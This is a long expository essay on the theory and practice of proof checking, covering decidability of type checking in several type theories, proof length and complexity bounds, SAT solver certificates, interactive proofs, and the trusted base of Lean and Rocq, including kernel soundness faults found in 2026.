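Martin Hofmann showed in the 1990s that type checking in extensional type theory is undecidable. One proof uses a 1947 theorem by Emil Post and Andrey Markov, who found finite lists of equations about an associative operation on some symbols for which no program can decide which other equations follow. Given such a list and two expressions u and v, we can write a function that takes any type S with such an operation, along with proofs of the listed equations, and returns refl u. In extensional type theory, this function is a proof that u = v in every such S exactly when u = v follows from the list.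 A program that could check all terms could therefore decide which equations follow from the list, which Post and Markov proved impossible.

The proof assistant Nuprl, from Robert Constable's group at Cornell, nevertheless uses an extensional theory. Its users build a derivation, and Nuprl checks the derivation instead of a bare term. Wherever the derivation replaces a with b, it includes a proof of a = b, so the checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules.

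Types can also be missing from a term. System F, which Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds devised independently in the 1970s, allows one term to work for all types. For example, functions that return their input, whatever its type, have type ∀a. a → a, abbreviated here as I. The term λx : I. x [I] x takes such a function x, specialises it to the type I, and applies it to itself. A checker can confirm that x [I] has type I → I, so applying it to x gives a result of type I, and the whole term has type I → I.

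Without the annotations, this term is λx. x x, and the checker has to find both the type of x and how to specialise it, with infinitely many types to try. Joe Wells proved in 1994 that no program can decide, for every unannotated term, whether it has a given type. Every well-typed term of System F normalises, so the undecidability comes from having to recover the missing annotations, not from computations that run forever.

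### Lean's undecidable equality

Type checking in Lean's theory is undecidable because of a rule called proof irrelevance. Lean has a special universe of propositions, and the rule makes any two proofs of the same proposition definitionally equal. It suits ordinary mathematics, where it rarely matters how one proved a lemma. Mario Carneiro showed how the rule causes this undecidability in his 2019 master's thesis, and his slides outline the argument.

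Suppose we define a number as accessible if every larger number is accessible. If this definition is inductive, no number is accessible, because there is always a larger number that must be shown accessible first. The proposition "0 is accessible" is therefore false, but we can still write a term under the assumption that h is a proof of it. From h we get a proof h₁ that 1 is accessible, from h₁ a proof h₂ that 2 is accessible, and so on.

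Lean allows recursion on accessibility proofs, so for any program M we can define a function f. If M is still running after n steps, f(n, hₙ) is f(n + 1, hₙ₊₁); otherwise it is 0. Here h₀ is h.

Such a function normally computes only when its proof argument has the form "accessible because all larger numbers are", with the evidence given explicitly. The assumption h is a variable, so it doesn't have this form. But from h one can construct a proof that does, and proof irrelevance makes that proof definitionally equal to h. In the full theory, f can therefore always take another step.

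If M halts, f(0, h) becomes f(1, h₁), then f(2, h₂), and eventually 0. If M runs forever, so does this unfolding. Consider the term λh. refl 0 as a proof of "for every proof h that 0 is accessible, f(0, h) = 0". It is correct exactly when M halts, so a program that could check every term in Lean's theory could decide halting. (Carneiro's slides state this last condition the wrong way round.)

The statement has a proof whether or not M halts, because its hypothesis is false and anything follows from a falsehood. But no program can decide whether this particular term is a proof of it.

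If M halts, the chain of equalities is finite and anyone can write it out. The case where M runs forever is less secure, because one must also show that no indirect derivation makes f(0, h) equal to 0. The usual interpretation of Lean's theory in set theory cannot be used to show this, because h is a proof of something false and no set-theoretic object can represent it. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Carneiro called the fact needed here, that definitional equality does not collapse, "a very hard theorem".

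Carneiro (2018) announced a proof of *unique typing*, a related property under which all the types of a term are definitionally equal. While formalising that proof, he found an error in a technical lemma. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025), a paper on the second checker, therefore lists unique typing as a conjecture, though Carneiro still believes it is true.

### What the proof records

In all these theories, a machine can check complete derivations, so the correct terms are recursively enumerable. The theories differ in whether a machine can also recognise an incorrect term, which depends on how much of the derivation the term preserves.

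| Theory | What the checker receives | What it has to find | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensional Martin-Löf | Term | Equalities, by computing | Yes, but sometimes hopelessly slow |
| Rocq | Term | Equalities, by computing | Yes, if the theory normalises |
| Extensional | Term | Proofs of equations | No |
| Extensional, in Nuprl | Derivation | Nothing | Yes |
| System F, unannotated | Term | Types | No |
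| System F, annotated | Term with types | Nothing | Yes |
| Lean, full theory | Term | Equalities, including those from proof irrelevance | No |
| Objective type theory | Term with equality steps | Nothing | Yes, in quadratic time |

The last row is van den Berg and den Besten's own proposal, which builds on Geuvers and Wiedijk's idea of storing conversions in the proof. It removes definitional equality altogether. It replaces each computation rule with an axiom stating an equation, and a proof has to cite the axiom whenever it uses the equation. The checker then only substitutes and compares strings, and checking time grows at most quadratically with the input's length. But users have to supply steps that a computer would otherwise do. The theory is also weaker than the standard one, although van den Berg and den Besten claim that it suffices for all of constructive mathematics.

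### How Lean's kernel copes

Lean keeps its terms compact, but its checking is incomplete. The kernel, which performs the final check, tests for a narrower relation than the theory's definitional equality. Terms that pass the test are definitionally equal, but some definitionally equal terms fail it. The kernel can therefore reject a correct term, as timtyler wrongly believed proof checkers in general could.

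The kernel's relation is also not transitive: it can accept A = B and B = C but reject A = C. Suppose M is still running after 0 steps, and consider these three terms:

- A is f(0, h).
- B is f(0, h′), where h′ is the spelled-out proof that one can construct from h.
- C is f(1, h₁).

The kernel accepts A = B because h and h′ prove the same proposition, and it accepts B = C because B computes to C. But when it compares A with C directly, it can't compute A any further because h is only a name. It then compares the two terms part by part, finds 0 in one and 1 in the other, and rejects A = C.

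A user can work around this by mentioning B in the proof, which gives the kernel the missing step. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2019), Lean user Kevin Buzzard said he had never seen the problem "in real life", while another user, Chris Hughes, thought it happened quite a lot with recursion on accessibility proofs and almost nowhere else.

Even the narrower test can run forever. *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (Abel and Coquand, 2019) constructs, without any false assumption, a proof whose computation never ends. Carneiro's 2025 paper shows how to make Lean start this computation while checking an equation whose right-hand side is the number 1. Limits on depth and time stop many such runs. Carneiro's own checker stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical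 library.

### The "rec-missing-ih" case

In 2026, the gap between the two relations led to a proof of a false statement. Rejecting a few correct terms seems less serious, since users can add detail and try again. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, an entry in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, explains how the gap made the false proof possible.

When a user declares a new data type, the kernel generates a recursor, a function used to define things by recursion on that type and to prove things by induction. The recursor for the whole numbers takes a value z for 0 and a step function s, and has two computation rules: rec(0) = z and rec(n + 1) = s(n, rec(n)). The second input to s, rec(n), is the induction hypothesis. In general, when an object is built from other objects of the same type, the step function receives an induction hypothesis for each of them.

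The kernel looked for such ingredients in two separate passes, once when it wrote the recursor's type, which fixes how many inputs the step function takes, and once when it wrote the computation rule that supplies those inputs. The test declares a type with an ingredient that belongs to the new type only if two terms, related like A and C above, are equal.

To save time, the kernel kept a cache of equalities it had already established. The cache grouped equal terms, so after the kernel established A = B and B = C, all three were in one group and looking up A = C would succeed. But the kernel used the cache only when the two expressions had the same hash, a number computed from an expression that lets a program tell most expressions apart quickly. Otherwise, it compared the expressions from scratch, and for A and C that comparison failed.

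The hashes depended on the names of temporary variables, and the kernel used different names in the two passes. The test uses constants and padding chosen to make the hashes agree when the kernel writes the type and differ when it writes the rule. As a result, the step function in the recursor's type took four inputs, including an induction hypothesis, but the computation rule supplied only three.

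As a result, the next input took the place of the induction hypothesis. The test uses this to build a proposition that computes to Bool, the type whose two members are true and false. By proof irrelevance, any two members of a proposition are equal, so true equals false, which makes every statement provable.

This happened only because the kernel used both answers about A and C. The cached answer was correct, since they are equal in Lean's full theory. If the kernel had answered no both times, it would have rejected the declaration. Instead, when writing the rule, it treated a failure to show that A and C are equal as proof that they are different. In Lennon-Bertrand's terms, the kernel relied on its negative answers being correct, which an incomplete test does not guarantee.

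The fault affected the official kernel in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 and in the nightly build of 1 August 2026. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found it with the company's internal models, along with two other ways to prove a false theorem. All three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from sources they do not trust.

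Version 4.34.0 replaces the groups with a plain list of the pairs the kernel has compared, so the answer for A and C no longer depends on earlier comparisons. The kernel now also checks that the result of each computation rule has the recursor's declared result type. Checking only that the rule is well typed would have missed the fault, because a function with one input too few is still well typed.

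Running the official kernel again on an exported copy of the proof did not expose the error, since the affected versions generated the same broken recursor. According to the Arena, the repaired official kernel and eleven other checkers, including nanoda, written in Rust, and Carneiro's Lean4Lean, reject the test. Two others, rpylean and nyaya, accept it.

Lean4Lean's rejection of the declaration is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may have happened only because Lean4Lean used different variable names. Carneiro's 2024 slides describe Lean4Lean as a close copy of the official kernel, with the same kind of cache. The test's hashes were tuned to the official kernel's variable names, and even the affected versions rejected the declaration once a hash no longer matched.

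## How long can proofs get, and what does checking them cost?

A machine can check a complete proof in modest time relative to the proof's length. For the n-line proofs described at the start, comparing every line with every pair of earlier lines takes fewer than n³ comparisons. In practice, the length of proofs limits checking. Some provable statements have only very long proofs in a given system, sometimes too long to fit in the universe.

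### What short proofs of every tautology would imply

A tautology is a propositional formula that is true under every assignment of true and false to its letters. A truth table can prove that a formula is a tautology, but the table needs 2ⁿ rows for a formula with n letters. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether some other kind of proof is always short, and they needed a definition that covered every kind of proof.

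They defined a propositional proof system as, in effect, a program that takes a formula and a candidate proof and runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. The program must accept at least one candidate for every tautology and none for any other formula. Truth tables meet this definition, because checking a table is quick compared with writing it.

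The answer depends on two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and coNP. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. "Can this formula be true?" is in NP because an assignment that makes the formula true is such a certificate. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this formula a tautology?" is in coNP because an assignment that makes the formula false is a certificate for "no".

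Reckhow (1975) stated in his doctoral thesis that some proof system gives every tautology a proof of polynomial length exactly when NP = coNP. If such a system exists, its proofs are short certificates that a formula is a tautology, which puts the tautology question in NP. Cook had shown how to translate any coNP question into a tautology question, so all of coNP would lie in NP, and swapping "yes" and "no" shows that all of NP would lie in coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, tautologies have short certificates of some kind, and the program that checks them is a proof system.

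Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The relative efficiency of propositional proof systems*, noted that the best known upper bound on proof length was exponential in every system, and it still is. People have proved that some tautologies need long proofs in particular systems. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't each have one of n holes to themselves. Krajíček's *The Cook-Reckhow definition* traces this example to Cook and Reckhow's paper. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that proofs of the principle grow exponentially in resolution, a system whose only rule infers "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B".

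### A solver's certificate, by hand

A SAT solver is a program that looks for an assignment that makes a propositional formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins letters or negated letters with "or". If the solver finds an assignment, anyone can check it. If there is none, the solver can output a refutation, a list of further clauses that ends with the empty clause, which contains nothing that could be true.

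Here is a refutation of four clauses over p and q.

| Number | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p or q | premise |
| 2 | p or not q | premise |
| 3 | not p or q | premise |
| 4 | not p or not q | premise |
| 5 | q | If q is false, clause 1 makes p true and clause 3 makes p false |
| 6 | (empty) | Clause 5 makes q true, so clause 2 makes p true and clause 4 makes p false |

The checker confirms both added clauses by unit propagation, the rule that if all but one of the items in a clause are false, the remaining item must be true. For each added clause, it assumes the clause is false and applies this rule until it reaches a contradiction, without guessing any values. Clause 5 is necessary because every premise has two items, so propagation cannot start from the premises alone.

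Solvers also add clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as the addition can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Suppose a problem asks for a way to divide some numbers into two interchangeable parts. The solver may assume that a particular number is in the first part, because if a solution puts it in the second, swapping the parts gives a solution with it in the first. DRAT, the standard format for refutations, allows such steps, and a checker can confirm them by unit propagation too. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, note that checking a DRAT refutation takes at most cubic time.

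### Two very large proofs

Heule, Kullmann and Marek used such a refutation to solve a problem for which Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize. A Pythagorean triple consists of whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². One can divide the numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two parts so that neither contains a triple, but not the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A computer checks the division of the first 7,824 numbers in about a second, but the proof that no division works for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

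The solver showed that in every good division of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. The rest of the argument for impossibility is easy to follow. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², 7,825 can't go in either part.

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) solved a similar problem. It showed that 160 is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no solution of a + b = c is all one colour. With two colours, the answer is 4, and unit propagation proves it. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue because 2 + 3 = 5.

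With five colours there are far too many cases for this, so Heule split the problem into about ten million subproblems and solved them on a cluster. One part of the proof shows that the subproblems cover every case. Another part, which adds almost a million clauses, justifies treating the colours as interchangeable.

| | Pythagorean triples | Schur Number Five |
|---|---|---|
| Subproblems | 1,000,000 | 10,330,615 |
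| Time to solve | About 4 CPU years | Just over 14 CPU years |
| Proof given to a verified checker | 389 terabytes | 2.18 petabytes, compressed |
| Time for the verified check | 2,608 CPU days | 15.6 CPU years |

The checkers in the table are verified, meaning someone has proved the checking algorithm correct with a proof assistant. The Pythagorean figures for proof size and checking come from *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), which describes a later run that regenerated the proof in a more detailed format.

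For Schur Number Five, checking took more CPU time than solving. Besides the 15.6 CPU years for the check, Heule spent 20.5 converting the proof into a form the verified checker could read. As a result, people can trust the answer without trusting the solver or the heuristics he built for it. He left only the translation of the colouring problem into clauses unverified, because a dozen lines of simple C code can do it.

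A proof that a colouring exists is much easier to check. *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (2026) shows that six colours suffice for the numbers up to 537 by listing the numbers in each colour. A reader can confirm this by checking about 72,000 sums. Heule expected that finding the exact sixth Schur number might be beyond any computational method.

### Faster checkers for solver proofs

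A DRAT proof doesn't record which clauses to use in each propagation, so the checker has to search for them. The LRAT format lists them, as the last column of the table for p and q does, which makes the checker faster and easier to verify. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) reports that a checker verified with the ACL2 theorem prover confirmed 68,667 added clauses in under nine seconds, almost as fast as unverified software.

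*Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) describes cake_lpr, a checker proved correct down to its machine code. It accepts LRAT proofs and a stronger kind of step, which gives short proofs of the pigeonhole principle without introducing new letters. The organisers of the 2020 SAT Competition, where solvers compete for speed, used it to check claims that formulas were unsatisfiable. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, cake_lpr and a related tool now check solvers' answers in the annual competitions.

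*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a verified LRAT checker, built by AI agents, that ran about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on proofs of up to 150 megabytes. The timings come from one busy laptop. The faster checker's guarantee depends on the Rust compiler, whereas cake_lpr's covers the compiled program. Some neural network verifiers also produce certificates that can be checked separately.

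### How a stronger system shortens proofs

Heule, Kullmann and Marek wondered whether their theorem has a proof that people can read, or whether a gigantic case distinction is the best possible proof. The answer may depend on the proof system, since a stronger system can have much shorter proofs of the same theorem.

In 1936 Gödel announced that there is no computable limit on how much shorter proofs can become when one moves from first-order to second-order arithmetic. For any computable function φ, some statement provable in first-order arithmetic has a second-order proof of some length n, but all its first-order proofs are longer than φ(n).

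Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a short argument for results of this kind. Let C be the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Second-order arithmetic proves C, but Peano arithmetic, if consistent, does not. For any statement A, second-order arithmetic can prove "C or A" by proving C and then adding "or A", so this proof is hardly longer than A itself.

Peano arithmetic also proves some of these statements "C or A". If φ limited the length of those proofs, a program could decide whether Peano arithmetic proves "C or A" by computing the limit and checking every candidate proof up to that length. But Peano arithmetic proves "C or A" exactly when Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "not C" proves A. This extended theory is consistent because Peano arithmetic doesn't prove C. No program can decide what a consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic proves, so φ can't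 be a limit.

### Boolos's "A Curious Inference"

The argument above doesn't produce a particular statement with a huge gap between its proofs. George Boolos gave one in his 1987 paper "A Curious Inference". It has five premises, each holding for all n and x:

- f(n, 1) = s(1)
- f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
- f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
- D(1)
- If D(x), then D(s(x))

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 abbreviates s(s(s(s(1)))). If s means "the next number", the first three premises define a function that grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. f(4, 3) is 65,536, so f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

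The obvious first-order proof uses the first three premises to rewrite f(5, 5) as s(s(…s(1)…)), then starts from D(1) and applies the last premise once for each s. Lemmas can shorten this proof, but not enough to make it practical to write out. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) quotes Boolos's result that any derivation in an ordinary textbook system needs at least f(4, 4) symbols. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure comparable to f(5, 5), but for systems that can't use intermediate lemmas.

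The second-order proof avoids computing f(5, 5). Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, and it is part of any other inductive set. The proof shows that f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are, by induction on n and, within that, on x:

1. For n = 1, f(1, 1) is s(1), which is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, then so is f(1, s(x)), because it equals s(s(f(1, x))).
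2. Now suppose the claim holds for n and every x in N. f(s(n), 1) is s(1), which is in N. If f(s(n), x) is in N, call it y. Then f(s(n), s(x)) equals f(n, y), which is in N because the claim holds for n.

Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too. By the last two premises, the objects with property D form an inductive set, so they include all of N, and D(f(5, 5)) follows.

This argument uses comprehension, the principle that every formula defines a set. To do the induction on n, we need the set of all n such that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N, and the definition of N already refers to all sets. The premises provide no substitute, and in particular we can't use D in place of N, because D may also hold of objects that aren't reachable from 1, and the premises don't allow induction over those.

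Adding first-order axioms for sets, including comprehension, makes a short first-order proof possible. So the reduction in length comes from the extra axioms, which is consistent with the earlier point that Henkin and full semantics share the same proof system.

Ketland formalised the argument as fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified each of them quickly. Benzmüller and colleagues tried to get automated provers to find the proof. The provers failed when given only the premises and the conclusion, because they couldn't generate the definitions they needed. When the researchers supplied two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for "f(x, y) is in N", several provers found the necessary lemmas without further help. A single combined definition was also enough.

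### Decidable theories with enormous costs

A theory can be decidable and still take far too long to decide. Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the integers with addition and order but no multiplication. It can express "every number is even or odd" as "for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1".

*Bounds on the Automata Size for Presburger Arithmetic* cites a lower bound that Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin published in 1974. Any procedure that decides Presburger arithmetic takes at least doubly exponential time on some sentences, roughly 2^(2^(cn)) steps for a sentence of length n and some constant c. The bound holds even for procedures that can guess a proof and then check it. If every true sentence had a much shorter proof in some system with a polynomial-time checker, such a procedure could guess and check that proof in less time than the bound allows. So in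 every system with a polynomial-time checker, some true sentences have only proofs of doubly exponential length.

The same source reports that a standard decision procedure takes at most triply exponential time. *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014) explains that much of the complexity comes from alternating "for every" and "there is". Fixing the number of alternations lowers it by roughly one exponential.

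Small additions to the language of Presburger arithmetic can make the theory much harder to decide. *The complexity of Presburger arithmetic with power or powers* (Benedikt, Chistikov and Mansutti, 2023) shows that the theory can still be decided in triply exponential time after adding a predicate for "is a power of 2". Adding the function that takes x to 2ˣ makes its complexity non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide it.

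The theory of real closed fields describes the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. Alfred Tarski proved it decidable by showing how to remove quantifiers. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes "b² ≥ 4c". George Collins's method from 1975 takes doubly exponential time. James Davenport and Joos Heintz later found formulas whose shortest quantifier-free equivalents are doubly exponentially long, so any method that writes out the equivalents needs at least doubly exponential time. The known lower bound for just deciding whether a sentence is true is only exponential.

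WS1S is a theory of the whole numbers with successor that allows quantifying over numbers and finite sets of numbers. It is closely related to the theory into which we translated temporal logic. Its decision procedure turns a formula into an automaton, and each alternation of quantifiers can make the automaton exponentially larger. Albert Meyer proved in the 1970s that no decision procedure for WS1S can avoid non-elementary growth. He and Larry Stockmeyer also showed that a circuit that decides all WS1S sentences of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, more than would fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton.

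| Theory | Least time needed in the worst case | Time that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Presburger arithmetic | Doubly exponential | Triply exponential |
| Presburger with "is a power of 2" | Doubly exponential | Triply exponential |
| Presburger with the function 2ˣ | Non-elementary | Non-elementary |
| Real closed fields | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| WS1S | Non-elementary | Non-elementary |

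The proofs of lower bounds like these resemble the proof that halting is undecidable. *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity* describes Manuel Blum's 1966 result about halting within a time limit. Running the program for that long decides the question, but Blum proved that every procedure must take about that much time on infinitely many inputs. For the same reason, checking that a program is safe for a limited time can take a lot of computation. Short formulas in an expressive theory can describe very long computations, so deciding the formulas must also take a long time.

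### Randomness and interaction

A checker that accepts a small chance of error can avoid reading most of a proof. The PCP theorem ("probabilistically checkable proofs"), from the early 1990s, shows that any certificate for an NP question can be rewritten so that the checker reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the certificate is. The checker always accepts a correct certificate. If the claim is false, it rejects any purported certificate at least half the time, and repeating the test makes the chance of error as small as desired. Someone still has to produce the original proof and rewrite it in a longer form.

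In an interactive proof, a checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Suppose the prover claims that the four clauses over p and q can't all be true. The checker turns each clause into a polynomial that is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. For example, "p or q" becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Let P(p, q) be the product of the four polynomials. The prover's claim is true exactly when the values of P over the four assignments to p and q add up to 0.

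1. The prover sends g(p) = 2p(1 − p), which it says is P(p, 0) + P(p, 1). The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 0.
2. The checker picks a random value for p, say 3, and computes g(3) = −12.
3. The prover sends h(q) = (3 − 2q)(1 + 2q)(3q − 2)(1 − 3q), which it says is P(3, q). The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = −6 − 6 = −12.
4. The checker picks a random value for q, say 2. It computes h(2) = 100, works out P(3, 2) from the original clauses, and also gets 100.

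If the clauses could all be true, the prover would have to send a wrong g to pass the first step. Two different polynomials of degree at most 4 agree at no more than four points, so a random value from a large range almost certainly gives different results. The prover then has to send a wrong h to hide the difference, and the last step almost certainly detects the error. With n letters this takes n rounds, while a truth table has 2ⁿ rows. In practice the arithmetic is modulo a large prime to keep the numbers manageable.

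Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, a result known as IP = PSPACE. Unlike an ordinary proof, the record of such an exchange convinces only people who trust that the values used were random, because a prover who knew them in advance could have forged the answers.

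A checker can question two provers who can't communicate and compare their answers, as a detective does with separated suspects. Ordinary provers can convince a polynomial-time checker of any claim that has a certificate of exponential length, and provers who share quantum entanglement can do much more (Lin, 2025, *MIPco=coRE*). Entanglement correlates the results of their measurements without letting them send messages. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that entangled provers can convince the checker that a program halts, no matter how long it runs. Their theorem is called MIP* = RE, where RE stands for "recursively enumerable". For every program, there is a question-and-answer game that the provers can win with a probability as close to 1 as they like if the program halts, but less than half the time if it doesn't.

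This theorem gives no way to certify that a program never halts. Lin's preprint claims that a different mathematical model of entanglement does. Each prover measures a separate quantum system in the model behind MIP* = RE, while in Lin's model both measure a single system, which may be infinite, and the order of their measurements makes no difference. Lin argues that provers of this kind can win a game with certainty if a program runs forever, and less than half the time if it halts. *On the complexity of zero gap MIP* (2020) had already noted that such games can certify only claims of this type, but it was still open whether they could certify all of them.

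Lin's result doesn't provide a finite certificate of non-halting. Suppose that for every program that runs forever, some strategy on a finite quantum system won Lin's game more than half the time. A computer could then search through increasingly accurate approximations of all such strategies and list exactly the programs that never halt. Combined with a list of the programs that do halt, this would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So for some programs that run forever, provers limited to finite quantum systems can't win the game more than half the time.

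## How far can the checking program itself be trusted?

A proof checker is itself a program, and if it has a fault, its acceptance of a proof is weak evidence that the proof is correct. In 2026 people used AI models to look for faults in Rocq and Lean, and found several ways to make each of them accept a proof of False, a statement that no consistent theory can prove and that implies every other statement. The "rec-missing-ih" fault and almost all the other Lean faults matter mainly to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust.

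### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

A proof assistant contains a lot of code for reading input, searching for proofs and displaying results, but users don't have to trust most of it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a large Lean project, explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it. Designers have two main ways to make sure that every proof goes through the kernel.

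Robin Milner introduced one of them in the 1970s in a system called Edinburgh LCF. In an LCF-style proof assistant, theorems are values of a special data type, and only the kernel's functions can create them. For the small system with axiom patterns A1 and A2, three functions are enough:

- a1(A, B) returns the theorem A → (B → A).
- a2(A, B, C) returns the theorem (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)).
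- mp(S, T) returns the theorem B if S is the theorem A → B and T is the theorem A. Otherwise it fails.

The five-line proof of p → p becomes the expression mp(mp(a2(p, p → p, p), a1(p, p → p)), a1(p, p)).

Users can write programs of any size that call these functions. A mistake in such a program can make it fail or prove something nobody wanted, but it can't produce a theorem that the rules don't allow. The programming language enforces this, so its compiler belongs to the trusted base, meaning everything that a proof's conclusion depends on but the proof does not establish. Harrison's proof assistant, HOL Light, follows this design with ten rules of inference and three axioms.

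Nicolaas de Bruijn took a different approach in his Automath project, which began in 1967. A system of this kind writes out each proof in full so that a separate, simple program can check it, a requirement logicians call the de Bruijn criterion. Lean and Rocq meet it because they store proofs as terms, and anyone who distrusts the official kernel can write another program to check the same terms. An LCF-style system can discard each step after performing it, which saves memory but leaves nothing for a second program to check.

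In both designs, the kernel can stay small while the library grows. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that Lean's kernel has little mathematics built into it. The real numbers and the theorems about them are in the library, and a new proof can build on hundreds of thousands of earlier ones without enlarging the kernel.

### What else has to be correct

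The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. If a library defined multiplication wrongly, its theorems about "multiplication" would be about some other operation. Lean also lets users add their own notation, which can make the displayed statement misleading. The Lean manual warns that even rerunning the kernel is meaningful only if nobody has used Lean's extensibility to change how Lean interprets the statement.

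Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. The person who wants a proof writes the statement in one file, and someone else submits a proof in another. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator confirms that the two files match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that it type-checks. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) describes a test of the matching in which Comparator rejected the proof after a constant in the statement was changed from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812.

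A single false axiom can make everything provable, so it matters which axioms a proof uses. Most Lean proofs use at most three: equivalent propositions are equal, objects one has chosen to identify with each other become equal, and one can choose an element from every non-empty type. A Lean command lists the axioms behind a theorem, but *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports that the command can miss some that enter through imported data types. The researchers wrote a script that traces every dependency from scratch.

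Some proofs never reach the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a fault in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let a search command report success without producing a theorem the kernel had checked. Metaprograms, which are programs that run inside Lean to construct proofs, can also add theorems without a check. Replaying a finished library catches such theorems, because a separate process resubmits every stored definition and theorem to the kernel. For the result on quadratic fields, the replay covered 123,010 definitions and theorems, including the parts of Lean's own libraries that the proof uses. But a replay with the same kernel can't reveal a fault in that kernel.

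Compiled code adds much more to the trusted base. Some proofs consist mainly of calculation, which the kernel does slowly, so Lean's native_decide command runs the calculation as compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses this command to check a huge search through cases. Its proof therefore relies on Lean's compiler and runtime (the code that manages memory while a program runs), a C compiler, and an arithmetic library. Lean also doesn't confirm that the compiled code matches the definitions in the proof, and the paper shows with a toy example that a mismatch can make Lean accept a proof of False. The researchers re-ran about one percent of their calculations in a way that avoids this risk, and the paper includes a second proof in which the kernel does every calculation.

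*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) lists the whole trusted base of a proof of this kind: the kernel, the axioms, the compiler and interpreter that run 25 calculations, and the formal statement with its four short definitions. The axioms include two published results that the researchers cite without a formal proof.

Hardware can fail too, as the Pentium division error showed. Checking the proof again on a different kind of processor guards against most such errors.

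### The faults found in 2026

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from experts, to look for faults in Rocq and Lean. He found seven proofs of False that Rocq's kernel accepted, but none that Lean's official kernel accepted. But an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a kernel rejects every invalid proof. By the end of July, other people had found two faults in Lean's kernel.

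Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first fault. Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already has simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. According to the release notes *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the fault did not affect people who use Comparator.

A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed the second fault. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of Chris Bailey's nanoda, the main independent checker. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported the fault. Lean's developers fixed it within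 an hour and released the fix the same day.

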